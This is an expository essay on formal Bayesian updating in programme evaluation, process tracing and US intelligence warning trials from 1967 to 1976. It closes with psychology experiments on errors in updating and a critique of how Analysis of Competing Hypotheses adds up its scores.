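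Deke and Finucane recommend repeating the calculation with a different prior, such as one centred on zero. In this example, the zero-centred prior gives 80%, and even the more generous prior for knowledge gives 87%, so the choice of prior hardly matters. It matters more in small studies. If the standard error were 0.20, the same three priors would give results from 62% to 77%.

The choice of prior is still open to challenge. For many outcomes, such as knowledge, Deke and Finucane had no current meta-analysis of teen pregnancy programmes, so they took the prior from a federal collection of education studies. If published studies exaggerate effects, a prior built from them will too. Deke and Finucane also warn that the result is the probability that the programme worked for the students in the study, not the probability that it will work at another school.

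Deke sees no reason to insist on 95% before acting. In Wogan's interview he compares the decision to a football bet, where someone offered even money on a team with a 68% chance of winning should take it. The threshold works like the editor's threshold for publishing, except that it depends on the costs and benefits of funding a programme rather than printing a story. IDinsight's *Informing specific decisions with data and evidence* similarly advises evaluators to fit their methods to the decision, since some decision-makers will accept a good deal of uncertainty.

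### Who uses it

US agencies have given BASIE some support. The Department of Education published a guide, Deke, Finucane and Thal's *The BASIE (BAyeSian Interpretation of Estimates) Framework for Interpreting Findings* (2022). Evaluators applied the method to Making Proud Choices, a teen pregnancy prevention programme, and the federal Office of Population Affairs (OPA 2023) issued instructions for a spreadsheet that does the arithmetic. A Mathematica researcher describes a similar approach to school districts' technology pilots in Brookings' *Moving beyond p-values to help school districts make smarter decisions*. But Mathematica's own staff did most of this work, so it is weak evidence that other evaluators have adopted the method.

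In *Why Bayesian Statistics Might Be the Right Approach for Making Policy*, written for MDRC, a large American evaluation organisation, Michalopoulos and Zhu (2026) say that significance testing has been the standard approach for decades and that social scientists have not often used Bayesian methods. Nobody seems to have surveyed evaluators to find out how often they use them.

Missing inputs can't fully explain why evaluators of school programmes seldom use formal Bayesian updating, since they have meta-analyses to draw on and a spreadsheet can do the calculation. In Wogan's interview, Finucane adds that the more complex models used to be hard to compute, and that people associated Bayesian methods with personal belief, which seemed a poor basis for public policy. Deke answers the worry about personal belief by treating the prior as a frequency, such as how often earlier programmes worked,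 rather than an opinion.

Evaluators also have an institutional reason to aim for statistical significance, because many of their audiences focus on it. In a webinar for grantees, Mathematica (2021) suggested reporting a Bayesian probability alongside the usual p-value, but still hoped that the grantees' results would be significant for these audiences, which included a recently revived federal review of the evidence on teen pregnancy programmes. If a reviewer looked only at p-values, a grantee with an 83% chance of having helped and a p-value of 0.32 would gain little from reporting the 83%.

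Professional opinion has been moving against this convention. The American Statistical Association warned in 2016 against basing policy decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, and in December 2025 a piece in the American Evaluation Association's newsletter (2025) told evaluators to "stop hiding behind p-values". Evaluators still needed this advice nearly ten years after the 2016 warning, which suggests that practice has changed slowly.

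### Tracing a cause in a single case

Suppose a charity campaigns against fees at public clinics, and the government then abolishes them. An evaluator can't observe what the government would have done if the charity had stayed silent, so she might use contribution analysis, a method developed by the Canadian evaluator John Mayne. She writes down how the campaign was supposed to work: the charity would publish figures on patients turned away, newspapers would report them, and officials would raise the problem with the minister. She then gathers evidence for each step, considers what else could explain the decision, and looks for more evidence where the account is weakest. The result is a reasoned argument, usually without a number, that the campaign contributed to the decision.

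Evaluators can judge each piece of evidence in such an argument using process tracing, a method they borrowed from political scientists, who developed it to explain single events. In a hoop test, they look for evidence that should exist if the claim is true. If the campaign influenced the minister, for example, officials should have known about its figures before the decision. Finding that they didn't would seriously weaken the claim, but finding that they did would prove little, because officials read many things that don't affect their decisions.

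A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false. An example would be a cabinet memo that recommends abolishing the fees and repeats an arithmetical error from the charity's report. Failing to find such a memo would do little to weaken the claim, since most influence is never recorded in a memo.

These tests are easy to translate into probabilities. Suppose there was a 95% chance that officials would know the figures if the campaign mattered and a 50% chance if it didn't. Finding that they knew has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.50, or 1.9, which raises a 50% probability that the campaign mattered to about 66%. Finding that they didn't know has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.50, or 0.1, which lowers it from 50% to about 9%. The table adds invented numbers for the memo and for the two other tests that process tracers commonly distinguish.

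| Test | Trace probable if claim true | Trace probable if claim false | From 50%, if found | From 50%, if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

The test names mark regions on a continuous scale, and evidence can fall anywhere between them. If officials would have known the figures with 80% probability even without any influence, failing the hoop test would still count heavily against the claim, but passing it would raise the claim's probability only from 50% to 54%. An evaluator who reports only that the claim "passed a hoop test" doesn't tell the reader how strongly the evidence supports it.

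### The dispute over explicit numbers

In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) wanted researchers to state their probabilities as numbers, and gave guidelines for doing so. In an appendix, they reanalyzed Fairfield's earlier article on taxing economic elites in unequal democracies, replacing its process-tracing tests with an explicit Bayesian analysis. They described the exercise as the first of its kind. They accepted that nobody can specify these probabilities unambiguously, but thought that writing them down would show scholars exactly where they disagreed.

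Barbara Befani, who writes on evaluation methods, has promoted Bayesian process tracing for judging programmes, including in combination with contribution analysis. *Bayesian Answers*, a chapter of Humphreys and Jacobs's book *Integrated Inferences*, applies Bayesian updating both to correlations across many cases and to clues from a single case. In principle, an evaluator with a small trial and a good set of interviews could use both to reach one conclusion.

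Zaks (2020) objected in *Updating Bayesian(s)* that the method, as it stood, "introduces more bias than it corrects for". Zaks disputed several of its advertised benefits, including the claims that it prevents confirmation bias and that the order of the evidence makes no difference. Although the order does not change the result of the multiplication, it may well affect the numbers a researcher supplies, because a researcher who already favours one explanation can find the next document more probable under it.

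Defenders of the method replied in 2021 with an invented murder case to show how it should work. There are three hypotheses: Adam killed the victim alone, Bertrand did it alone, or Bertrand lured the victim to a place where Adam was waiting. A witness saw Adam's car near the scene, a credit card receipt places Bertrand at a distant restaurant half an hour before the body was found, and Bertrand had asked the victim in a voicemail to bring papers to an office near the scene. In a rejoinder, the critic applied equal priors and likelihoods that seemed cautious to the same case, and calculated a 92% probability that the two men had plotted together, although no evidence connected them.

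The rejoinder presented this as a warning that careful-looking calculations can produce great certainty from thin evidence. The certainty came from the inputs. The car and the receipt are as probable under the plot as if Adam acted alone, so only the voicemail separates those two hypotheses, with a probability of 60% under the plot and 5% if Adam acted alone. The equal priors also gave an elaborate conspiracy the same starting probability as a lone killer. If the plot had started at 5%, with the rest split between the two men acting alone, its final probability would have been about 56%. The calculation also assumed that nobody else could have done it.

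Other objections in the rejoinder are harder to answer. The probability of the receipt if Bertrand is the killer depends on whether he planned the murder and lent his card to someone as an alibi. It isn't clear whether the researcher should average over these possibilities or treat each as a separate hypothesis. The defenders also rely on peer reviewers to catch bad numbers, but most reviewers are experts on a study's subject and may not know the method.

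The murder case supports Fairfield and Charman's modest aim more than it supports any hope that the method will produce a trustworthy final figure. Anyone can find the doubtful prior in a few minutes because it is written down, whereas it could go unnoticed in a prose account of the same conspiracy. But a busy evaluator who has to defend nine likelihoods for three pieces of evidence may reasonably decide that her client would get most of the benefit from a written argument that marks the strongest and weakest evidence.

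### How readers of evaluations update

Whichever method the evaluator uses, a policymaker still has to combine the result with what she already believed. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, recorded people's probabilities before and after they saw new evidence, a record missing for analysts and reporters. They surveyed 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly government officials, and the rest were researchers or practitioners such as aid agency staff.

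Vivalt and Coville asked participants to consider hypothetical cash transfer and school meals programmes in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled in school. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects on enrolment, saw the results of two studies, and then assigned probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether one result was two percentage points better or worse than the participant had expected, and whether the results came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how precise it is. They could then calculate how far each person moved towards the new evidence, from 0 for someone who ignored it to 1 for someone who adopted it completely.

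Participants revised their beliefs more after good news than after bad news. The difference was about 0.17 on this scale, excluding extreme answers. This violates the martingale property because it makes upward revisions predictable. Participants also seemed to give too little weight to the width of the confidence intervals, but this result was noisier and was statistically significant in only one of three analyses.

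Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes. Their expectations resembled the spread of results in 36 real studies of cash transfers, so their optimism was not obviously wrong. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in how the groups updated, so research expertise did not clearly make people less prone to biases in updating.

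To see how much the biases might matter, Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant reading six studies. She would end up expecting a gain of 4.5 percentage points, close to the 4.1 that a Bayesian with the same prior would expect. The larger problem is that she would be overconfident. Her 95% range would be 2.2 points wide, while the Bayesian's would be 3.2.

The simulation describes a typical person, but individuals varied greatly. Only 55% of the measured responses fell between 0 and 1. The others moved away from the evidence or overshot it, which may reflect confusion, difficulty with the sliders or some other way of reasoning. The studies were hypothetical, and participants were not rewarded for accuracy.

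Precision did affect how participants wanted to spend real money, though probably less than it should have. In another part of the survey, 308 participants divided funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide confidence intervals for cash transfers gave them 8.4 percentage points less than those who saw narrow ones. Vivalt and Coville roughly estimate that the gap would have been 14.5 points if participants had not underestimated the width of the wide intervals.

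A follow-up with 877 online workers suggests that confidence intervals themselves cause part of the difficulty. The workers first spread probability over a programme's possible effects, then bid tokens for the results of a further study, after which they could revise their guess. For the most precise study, a Bayesian with their priors would have bid about 40 tokens, but they bid 22. For the least precise, a Bayesian would have bid 5, and they bid 17. They also bid more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval containing the same information. When Vivalt and Coville described the same studies by sample size, the bids moved closer to the Bayesian ones, to 26 tokens for the most precise study and 15 for the least precise. Evaluators can therefore improve their readers' updating a little, without asking them to calculate anything, by telling them how many people were in the study.

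## Bayesian trials inside US intelligence in the 1960s and 1970s

Between 1967 and 1976, the CIA repeatedly used formal Bayesian updating to estimate the chance of war. A programme evaluator can take a prior from the results of earlier programmes, but an analyst asked whether the Soviet Union would attack China the following month had no comparable record. Several of the people involved described how the trials went in papers that have since been declassified, and these papers are the fullest record of a profession trying the method.

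### Dividing the work between people and a computer

The design came from Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan whose research the US Air Force funded. His experiments suggested that people revise their odds too little when they have to combine many pieces of evidence in their heads. In one Michigan experiment that Zlotnick describes, students read an invented series of events and judged how much more probable each event was under various war hypotheses than under peace. When a student's own likelihood ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, the student typically estimated the overall odds at 2 to 1.

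Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, proposed having a computer combine the evidence. He split a decision into 13 tasks and assigned each to people, machines or both. People list the hypotheses and estimate a likelihood ratio for each new item of evidence, and the computer multiplies the ratios. In the full scheme the computer also picks the action with the highest expected value, but the CIA used only the part that produces probabilities.

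Edwards compared this system with three others in a large simulation and reported that it was at least twice as efficient as the next best. The scenarios were invented, so they had no correct probabilities. The result therefore shows that the computer drew firmer conclusions from the same data, which is an improvement only if the evidence justified them. If the items overlapped, some of the students' caution was sensible. In a smaller experiment that did have correct answers, the computer's odds were far better than people's own. The computer's odds were roughly right, though sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough.

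*Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) brought the design to a wider audience. A Navy contractor had already looked at how it might work in military intelligence. In *The Role of Plausible Reasoning Within Military Intelligence*, Blunt, Luckie and colleagues (1967) expected it to help with "bookkeeping", because analysts would have to write down judgements they normally left unstated. They also expected trouble with choosing the hypotheses, finding the numbers and handling items of evidence that depend on one another, and the CIA ran into all three problems.

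### Replaying the Cuban missile crisis

In the summer of 1967 the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence designed a test based on the Cuban missile crisis. Zlotnick and his colleagues asked how probable it had been in 1962, on the evidence then available, that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba. They set the odds for January 1962 at 10 to 1 against. The Soviet Union had never sent such missiles to any other country, and aerial photographs had not confirmed any of the more than 200 reports from agents and refugees that missiles were already on the island.

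They then gave each later item a likelihood ratio and a reliability rating. One item was friction between Cuba and the Soviet Union. Fidel Castro had removed a veteran Communist from the party leadership, and a source reported him complaining about the "men of Moscow". They judged this slightly less probable if the Soviet Union was about to trust him with missiles, so they gave it a ratio of 1 to 1.2 and a reliability of 80%. Another item was a remark attributed to a Cuban official, possibly Che Guevara, who compared NATO's bases to a belt around the Soviet Union and said that in September Cuba would be its buckle. They gave that a ratio of 1.5 to 1 and a reliability of only 50%.

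For reports that might be fabrications, the model raised the likelihood ratio to the power of the reliability rating:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^reliability

A worthless report has a reliability of 0, and any ratio raised to the power of 0 is 1, so the report does not change the odds. The two Cuban items together multiply the odds by (1/1.2)^0.8 × 1.5^0.5, or about 1.06. On their own, they would have moved the odds from 10 to 1 against to about 9.4 to 1 against.

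With all the evidence included, the odds were 3 to 1 against missiles in Cuba by mid-September 1962 and even by the end of the first week of October, about a week before a US spy plane photographed them. Zlotnick thought the September odds supported that month's official estimate, which had judged the missiles unlikely, but he stressed that the odds were already shifting fast.

The people who drew this impressive curve already knew the outcome, and they also chose the starting odds. The evidence from January to October multiplied the odds by ten, so an analyst who had begun at 100 to 1 against would still have been at 10 to 1 against in October. Zlotnick recognized this problem. Despite a huge collection effort, the reports covered comparatively few subjects, and he merged those about the same event, which left few items to outweigh the starting odds. He wrote that perhaps the best an analyst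 could do was to say how far the evidence had shifted the odds. He also wanted analysts to run the calculation several times with different figures and to use it to check ordinary analysis, never to replace it.

### Evidence that would not fit

By 1970 Zlotnick had a list of difficulties, and he explained most of them with examples from Cuba.

Evidence can lose value over time. In the summer of 1962 Soviet leaders gave public assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even if an analyst believed them, governments change their minds, so an assurance given in July is weaker evidence about policy in September. But the computer had already multiplied it in at its full original weight. Analysts could try to estimate in advance how fast each item would lose its value, or they could keep reappraising old evidence. Reappraisal gave up one of the method's main attractions, that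 an analyst had to judge each item only once.

Evidence can also affect the outcome it is supposed to predict. President Kennedy warned publicly several times in 1962 that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst who applied Bayes' rule mechanically would raise the odds of missiles, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to issue such warnings if they were coming. But Kennedy presumably hoped his warnings would lower those odds by deterring the Soviet leaders.

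Bayes' theorem can deal with this in principle, but Zlotnick found that analysts had trouble judging the likelihood ratio. He suggested that the analyst imagine the odds were even before the warning and estimate what they would be after it. Since the prior odds are then 1, her estimate is the likelihood ratio. The arithmetic works, but the analyst is again judging directly whether missiles are coming, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

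The "no missiles" hypothesis was a problem because it covered many possibilities. By late summer Soviet arms were arriving in Cuba in quantity, so the only believable version of "no missiles" was a large build-up of other weapons. Much of the evidence fitted that version nearly as well as it fitted missiles, so it barely changed the odds. The troop movements in Zlotnick's invasion example become weaker evidence for the same reason.

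Doubtful reports were perhaps the hardest evidence to weigh. When Cuban refugees said they had seen missiles near Havana, an analyst might rate them unreliable because she could not believe that the Soviet Union would do anything so foolish. Her opinion of the hypothesis would then determine the weight of the evidence for it. Zlotnick proposed treating the refugees' stories as events in themselves, and asking how much more probable such stories would be if missiles were coming than if they weren't, instead of asking whether the refugees were right. This at least let a hundred reports count for more than one. But refugees had been telling these stories for years when no missiles were there, so the ratio of the two probabilities could not be large.

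Zlotnick pointed out that conventional analysis has all of these problems too. This limited what the method could offer, because the computer could only correct mistakes in combining judgements, and many of the worst mistakes in intelligence are in the judgements themselves. Zlotnick conceded that a practical analyst would rather have more evidence of the kind that comes with actuarial statistics than any formal logic.

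### Six analysts and a war scare

In August 1969, after months of tension on the Sino-Soviet border, several US intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack on China within a month. In *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, Fisk reports how the CIA used the scare to compare computed probabilities with ordinary judgement while the outcome was still unknown, so that hindsight could not affect the results.

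On 30 August six senior analysts, each from a different office, gave their probabilities of an attack during September. Two said 20%, and the others said 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%. Some of this spread may have come from ambiguity in the question. Fisk describes the hypothesis variously as an attempt to destroy China's nuclear capabilities, a major attack and a nuclear attack, and these are not equally probable.

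Each week the analysts gave an overall estimate, as they would have done anyway, and listed the events of the past week that had influenced them. The organisers combined these lists into one, merging items that described the same thing. Every analyst then judged how probable each event would be if an attack was coming and if it was not. They also said how sure they were that each event had happened, since some of them disputed their colleagues' facts.

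The list could include events that had not happened. Analyst D, for example, might have noticed that the Soviet army had called up no reservists. Fisk doesn't print the likelihoods, but suppose D thought the absence of a call-up was 60% probable if an attack was coming and 95% probable if not. The likelihood ratio is about 0.63, which would lower his initial probability of an attack from 25% to 17%.

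The Soviet Union did not attack. For five of the six analysts, the computed probability had always been lower than the intuitive one, so anyone who relied on the computed figures would rightly have been less alarmed. The exception was Analyst B, who had started at 85% and whose computed figures were always higher than his own judgement.

This is very weak evidence for the method, because any procedure that lowers estimates looks good when nothing happens. Halving every analyst's estimate would have beaten intuition for all six, including Analyst B, but it would have been a terrible way to warn of a real war. The five successes out of six also don't count as five separate tests, because all six analysts were judging the same events and waiting for the same outcome. Advocates of the method believed that the computed figures would have risen above the intuitive ones before a real attack, but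 no attack came in September 1969, so the trial could not test that belief.

Fisk observed that Bayes' theorem is a mathematical truism and that no axiom guarantees an agency better warnings from applying it to analysts' guesses. He valued the trial for the record it produced. Before it, analysts had accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could tell who had considered what. Afterwards anyone could see that Analyst B had treated the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin's September visit to Peking as irrelevant, while Analyst E had taken it as a strong sign that war would not come. Fisk called this an accounting system for intelligence analysis. Analyst E agreed, and wrote that the exercise had exposed participants to lines of analysis of which they had been "dimly if at all aware". An agency could get most of this benefit by circulating the list and the likelihoods, without multiplying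 anything.

More live trials would not quickly have settled the matter either. As Zlotnick explained, the situation usually changes little from one week to the next, so most tests of a warning method end with nothing happening, and nobody can tell in advance which questions will end in surprise. If one warning question in fifty ended in an attack, an agency would need about 500 trials to observe ten attacks.

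### Regular reports, 1973 to 1976

The CIA nevertheless went from single experiments to regular publication. In late 1973 its Office of Political Research began a weekly Bayesian report on whether North Vietnam would launch a major offensive against the South. In February 1974 the US Intelligence Board, which included the various agencies, ordered a parallel version with analysts from across the government. Both ran until 13 June 1974. North Vietnam launched no major offensive in that time, but launched the one that won the war in 1975.

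An internal CIA critique (1974) drew on comments from several dozen readers and participants. Most analysts' initial attitudes ranged from scepticism to "scarcely veiled hostility", but they grew comfortable with numbers. Most spent between half an hour and two hours a week on the work. Early on, several complained that the formula was giving probabilities too low to believe. Their own estimates tended to drop to similar levels a week or two later, and in retrospect none of them felt that the computed figures had differed much from what they thought.

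The CIA critique took the delay as a sign that the formula overcomes people's reluctance to change their minds. That may be right, but analysts may also get used to seeing the same low number every week. The probabilities should have been falling anyway, because the question had a fixed deadline. An analyst who puts the chance of an offensive within ten weeks at 30%, with each week equally likely, should lower it to about 18% after five weeks without one.

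In weeks when no useful report arrived, the formula left analysts "frozen" at their previous figures, even though the lack of reports was itself informative. Participants compensated by adjusting the likelihoods they gave to other items. This improved the totals, but the written likelihoods no longer described the evidence beside them.

Schweitzer describes the fuller routine used in two later series. One, begun in the summer of 1974, covered the chance of war between the Soviet Union and China. The other covered the chance of war between Israel and its Arab neighbours and ran from that autumn until June 1976. On the first day of each round, analysts sent in items of one or two sentences, and a coordinator merged them into a list. By the next day each analyst, working alone, had returned their likelihoods. Drawing the charts and printing took two more days, so a report was at least three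 days old when it reached readers. This was tolerable for a slow-moving question but too slow to be useful in a crisis, when the best analysts would also have been too busy to take part.

To keep old evidence from piling up, Schweitzer's office asked each time about the next 30 days. It dropped evaluations once they were too old and recalculated from the analysts' starting probabilities, which it also refreshed at intervals. This dealt with stale evidence fairly well, but it regularly let the analysts' intuition influence the result again.

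A few analysts also cheated, choosing likelihoods to change the direction of their line on the chart when they disliked where it was heading. The early reports printed each analyst's name beside his line, which most readers who commented on the Vietnam series seemed to like. The charts also showed everyone the running total, though Edwards had found signs that it might be unwise to let people see it while they were estimating likelihoods. Schweitzer took the names off the computed chart and printed them only on the separate chart of hunches, where analysts could be as opinionated as they liked. By his account, the manipulation had always been rare, and this change almost entirely ended it.

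Readers liked the reports because they could see the trend, the range of disagreement and the evidence at a glance. Schweitzer suspected that this "informative brevity" explained more of the success than the validity of the technique did. The chart of hunches also tracked changes well without Bayes' theorem, so an office could have dropped the calculation and kept most of what readers liked.

As evidence of accuracy, Schweitzer could say only that his studies had "successfully predicted non-events". The computed probabilities of attack fell earlier than the analysts' intuitive estimates, as they had for most of Fisk's analysts. But none of the attacks they were assessing occurred while the reports were being produced, so a forecaster who answered 0% every time would have earned a perfect Brier score.

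### Percentages without Bayes

While the last of these reports were appearing, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, tried something that people sometimes confuse with them. James Marchio, a former intelligence officer, tells the story in Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, and again in a longer history, Marchio, in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*. (Both place the crisis in Fisk's trial in the late 1950s. Fisk's own dates show that it was 1969.)

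From January 1976, DIA analysts put percentages on judgements in some of their reports, with a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. Senior readers wanted the percentages. Robert Ellsworth, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, complained about vague phrases such as "it is believed", and Samuel Wilson, who became DIA's director that May, thought analysts should be able to give probabilities as weather forecasters did. The experiment did not require anyone to state a prior or a likelihood, so it involved no formal updating.

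DIA surveyed 750 readers, and 128 (17%) replied. Most of those favoured the percentages, but few liked the letters. The survey is weak evidence of what the other readers thought, and they may have had no opinion. In July 1976 DIA dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgements in its short notices. The percentages lasted until at least August 1977 and probably, in some form, for about two years more.

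### Why the efforts faded

*Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs* (Heuer, 1978) is the account closest to the Bayesian work. Richards Heuer ran the CIA division responsible for new methods of political analysis and later devised Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. He thought the new methods would always be a very small part of the agency's political research. Analysts wanted to explain a particular coup in Thailand using everything they knew about the country, and they distrusted anything that simplified it. He wrote that the narrative essay would remain the dominant form as long as policymakers asked questions such as what would happen in Yugoslavia after President Tito's death.

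The Bayesian method was confined to warnings of war, and the openness of other questions explains this better than the uniqueness of events does. Uniqueness can't be the whole obstacle, because the Bayesian reports used analysts' own probabilities and needed no record of similar cases. The method suits a question with a short list of answers, such as "Will Israel attack within 30 days?", better than an open one such as "What will happen after Tito?" Schweitzer likewise thought it useless for a topic like the future pattern of relations in the Middle East. But the openness of questions doesn't explain why the method also faded from warnings of war.

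The trials suggest some reasons why formal Bayesian updating is seldom used for warnings. The Vietnam analysts came to feel that the results roughly matched what they already thought. The method was slowest in a crisis, when speed was important, and after several years it had not produced a successful warning. Workload and fear of numbers don't explain much, because the calculation took little time and analysts learned to do it. Edward Proctor, who headed the CIA's analysis, read the Vietnam critique in draft and liked that the method forced analysts to deal with every item, but he complained that the paper did not discuss what should come next.

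Marchio's reasons mostly concern DIA's percentages, so applying them to the Bayesian reports requires some inference. He puts most weight on the departure of sponsors. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later, and Wilson's successor, Eugene Tighe, had doubted that expressing uncertainty explicitly "could be done or would be useful". The Bayesian work also depended on a sponsor. William Colby, the CIA's director, had suggested it, and Heuer recalled that saying the Director liked it "opened many doors". Colby left office in January 1976 and the Middle East series ended that June, which is consistent with the loss of a sponsor. But Schweitzer gives a simpler reason, that Lebanon's internal problems had pushed the Arab-Israeli question aside, and Heuer's division survived a reorganisation that December.

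Percentages may have failed to catch on because readers were indifferent to them. The 97 producers and users of intelligence interviewed for a 1977 CIA study seemed content with words such as "probably", and none of them held up the numerical experiments as an example to follow. This is hard to reconcile with the warm reception of the Bayesian charts, unless readers liked the charts without needing them. Henry Kissinger was unusual in having asked for betting odds when he was national security adviser.

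Limited training probably mattered less than Marchio's witnesses suggest. One former DIA analyst blamed it for some of the trouble with percentages. But the CIA had published a handbook of Bayesian analysis in 1975, and by early 1979 a government course that included the subject had taught 210 people, 44 of them from the CIA. One of the CIA graduates found no support for using any of it when he returned to his office, a problem that more courses would not have solved. The DIA analyst also said that nobody consistently tracked whether the judgements came true, which may have mattered more. Without that tracking, analysts could not check their calibration, and managers had no evidence to defend the numbers with.

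Some DIA analysts worried about false precision, fearing that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement. The CIA's own Bayesian enthusiasts gave the same warning but kept publishing numbers for more than two years, so the worry did not stop them while someone senior wanted the reports.

By 1976 a group discussing the problems of CIA analysis had concluded that many new methods were little more than "showpieces". According to Marchio, an advisory panel found in 1980 that political analysts generally knew about quantitative methods but rarely used them, partly because the agency valued daily reporting so highly. The panel added that nobody was responsible for seeing that new methods were developed. Heuer said decades later that his division had done some good work but, as far as he could tell, had made no lasting change to how analysts worked.

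Marchio writes that no definitive explanation has yet been found in the archives for why DIA dropped its percentages. It is also unclear who ended the Sino-Soviet series, or when. The most useful missing document would be a table of every probability from both agencies alongside what happened. A table of the Bayesian series alone would be full of possible events that did not happen, but DIA put percentages on major judgements of every kind for more than a year, and some of those must have concerned things that did occur.

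## Experiments on methods for weighing evidence

The CIA's trials could not show whether the computed probabilities were better than the analysts' own, because nobody knew how probable a war had really been. Psychologists avoid this difficulty by inventing problems that have a correct answer, so they can measure how far people's answers are from it and whether a method brings them closer.

### Revising too little and too much

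In Edwards's standard example, one urn holds 70% red poker chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones. Each of the four surplus reds multiplies the odds by 7/3, which makes the mostly red urn about 97% probable. Most people estimate the probability at 70% or 80%.

Psychologists call this conservatism. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, pooled results from 16 papers on problems like this one. Participants who were paid for accuracy typically behaved as if they had raised the likelihood ratio to the power of 0.38, which in Edwards's example gives 78%. The CIA used the same kind of formula in its Cuban test to discount doubtful sources, so people seem to treat perfectly reliable evidence as if it came from a doubtful source.

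One reason is that people look at a sample's proportions and overlook its size. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two decks of cards, one with two-thirds of its cards marked "a" and the other with one-third. Drawing four a's and two b's makes the first deck 80% probable, and drawing 40 and 20 makes it 99.9999% probable. Participants' median estimates were 68% and 70%. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, point to a similar failure with rare events, where people don't see that two weak signs, such as independent rumours of an attack, can together be strong evidence.

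Kahneman and Tversky also made famous base-rate neglect, an error that looks like the opposite of conservatism. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) describes their experiment. People read about Jack, who likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles, and judged how likely he was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the description came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, the other that it came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. However strongly the description suggests an engineer, the odds on "engineer" should be 5.4 times higher in the second group. Over five such descriptions, the average answer was 50% in the first group and 55% in the second, so the odds were only 1.2 times higher.

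A person can make both errors at once, giving too little weight both to new evidence and to what she knew before. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure of something and gets weak evidence in its favour, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. She should move to 93%. If she gives her prior too little weight, by taking the square root of the prior odds, she ends up at 82%, less sure than before she got the evidence.

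Whether people overreact to evidence depends partly on how strong it is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) showed 500 people a single card and asked which of two decks it came from. People reacted too weakly when the likelihood ratio was 2 or more and too strongly when it was below 1.5. Earlier experiments had mostly used strong evidence, which helps explain why they found so much underreaction. Basketball fans showed the same pattern, overreacting to early baskets in an imagined game and underreacting to late ones. The pattern also appeared in the prices of sports bets and stock options.

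The formula that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to the card experiment implies that an average participant would treat the Israeli finance minister's remark as having a ratio of 1.31 instead of 1.24. This error hardly matters for one item, but after ten separate items of that strength, an analyst who made it each time would go from 10% to 63% instead of 48%. She would also treat a strong item, with a ratio of 19, as if its ratio were about 7.

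Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, trace the pattern to limited attention. In their model, people start from the strength of evidence they have learned to expect from experience and adjust only partly to the actual strength of the evidence they see. Neglecting several features at once can make people overreact to strong evidence too, so an agency could not apply one simple correction to every analyst.

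People also make mistakes when they don't know where evidence comes from. In *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*, Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton (2018) told 255 people about two nations that had each tested six missiles, one with a single success and the other with four. Then a missile of unknown origin detonated. One group judged who had fired it and gave the more successful nation a 78% probability on average, close to the correct 80%. The detonation should also slightly raise the estimated success rate of both nations, since either could have fired the missile. In a group that estimated the success rates without first judging who had fired, only about a quarter raised both, while 35% raised only the likelier nation's, as if it had certainly fired. An analyst makes the same mistake by attributing an unclaimed attack to the likeliest group and then counting it as further evidence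 that the group carries out such attacks.

### How ACH works

Benjamin lists three ways to reduce such errors: present the problem differently, train people to think about it correctly, or do the calculation for them. Edwards and the CIA tried the third. Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a worksheet that requires only addition, spread through the intelligence agencies instead. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, a 2004 law required American agencies to use structured techniques, of which ACH is one of the best known.

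An analyst using ACH first lists all the hypotheses and then the significant evidence. She draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from 2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent). She removes items that don't help tell the hypotheses apart. Then she adds up the negative ratings in each column and ranks first the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero. Finally, she checks whether the ranking depends on a few critical items, reports her conclusions and names future events that would change them.

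The weak point is the adding up, as Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, show with an example:

| Item | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 |
| ACH score | −2 | −1 |

Four of the five items strongly support A, and almost nothing supports B. But only negative ratings count, so B wins.

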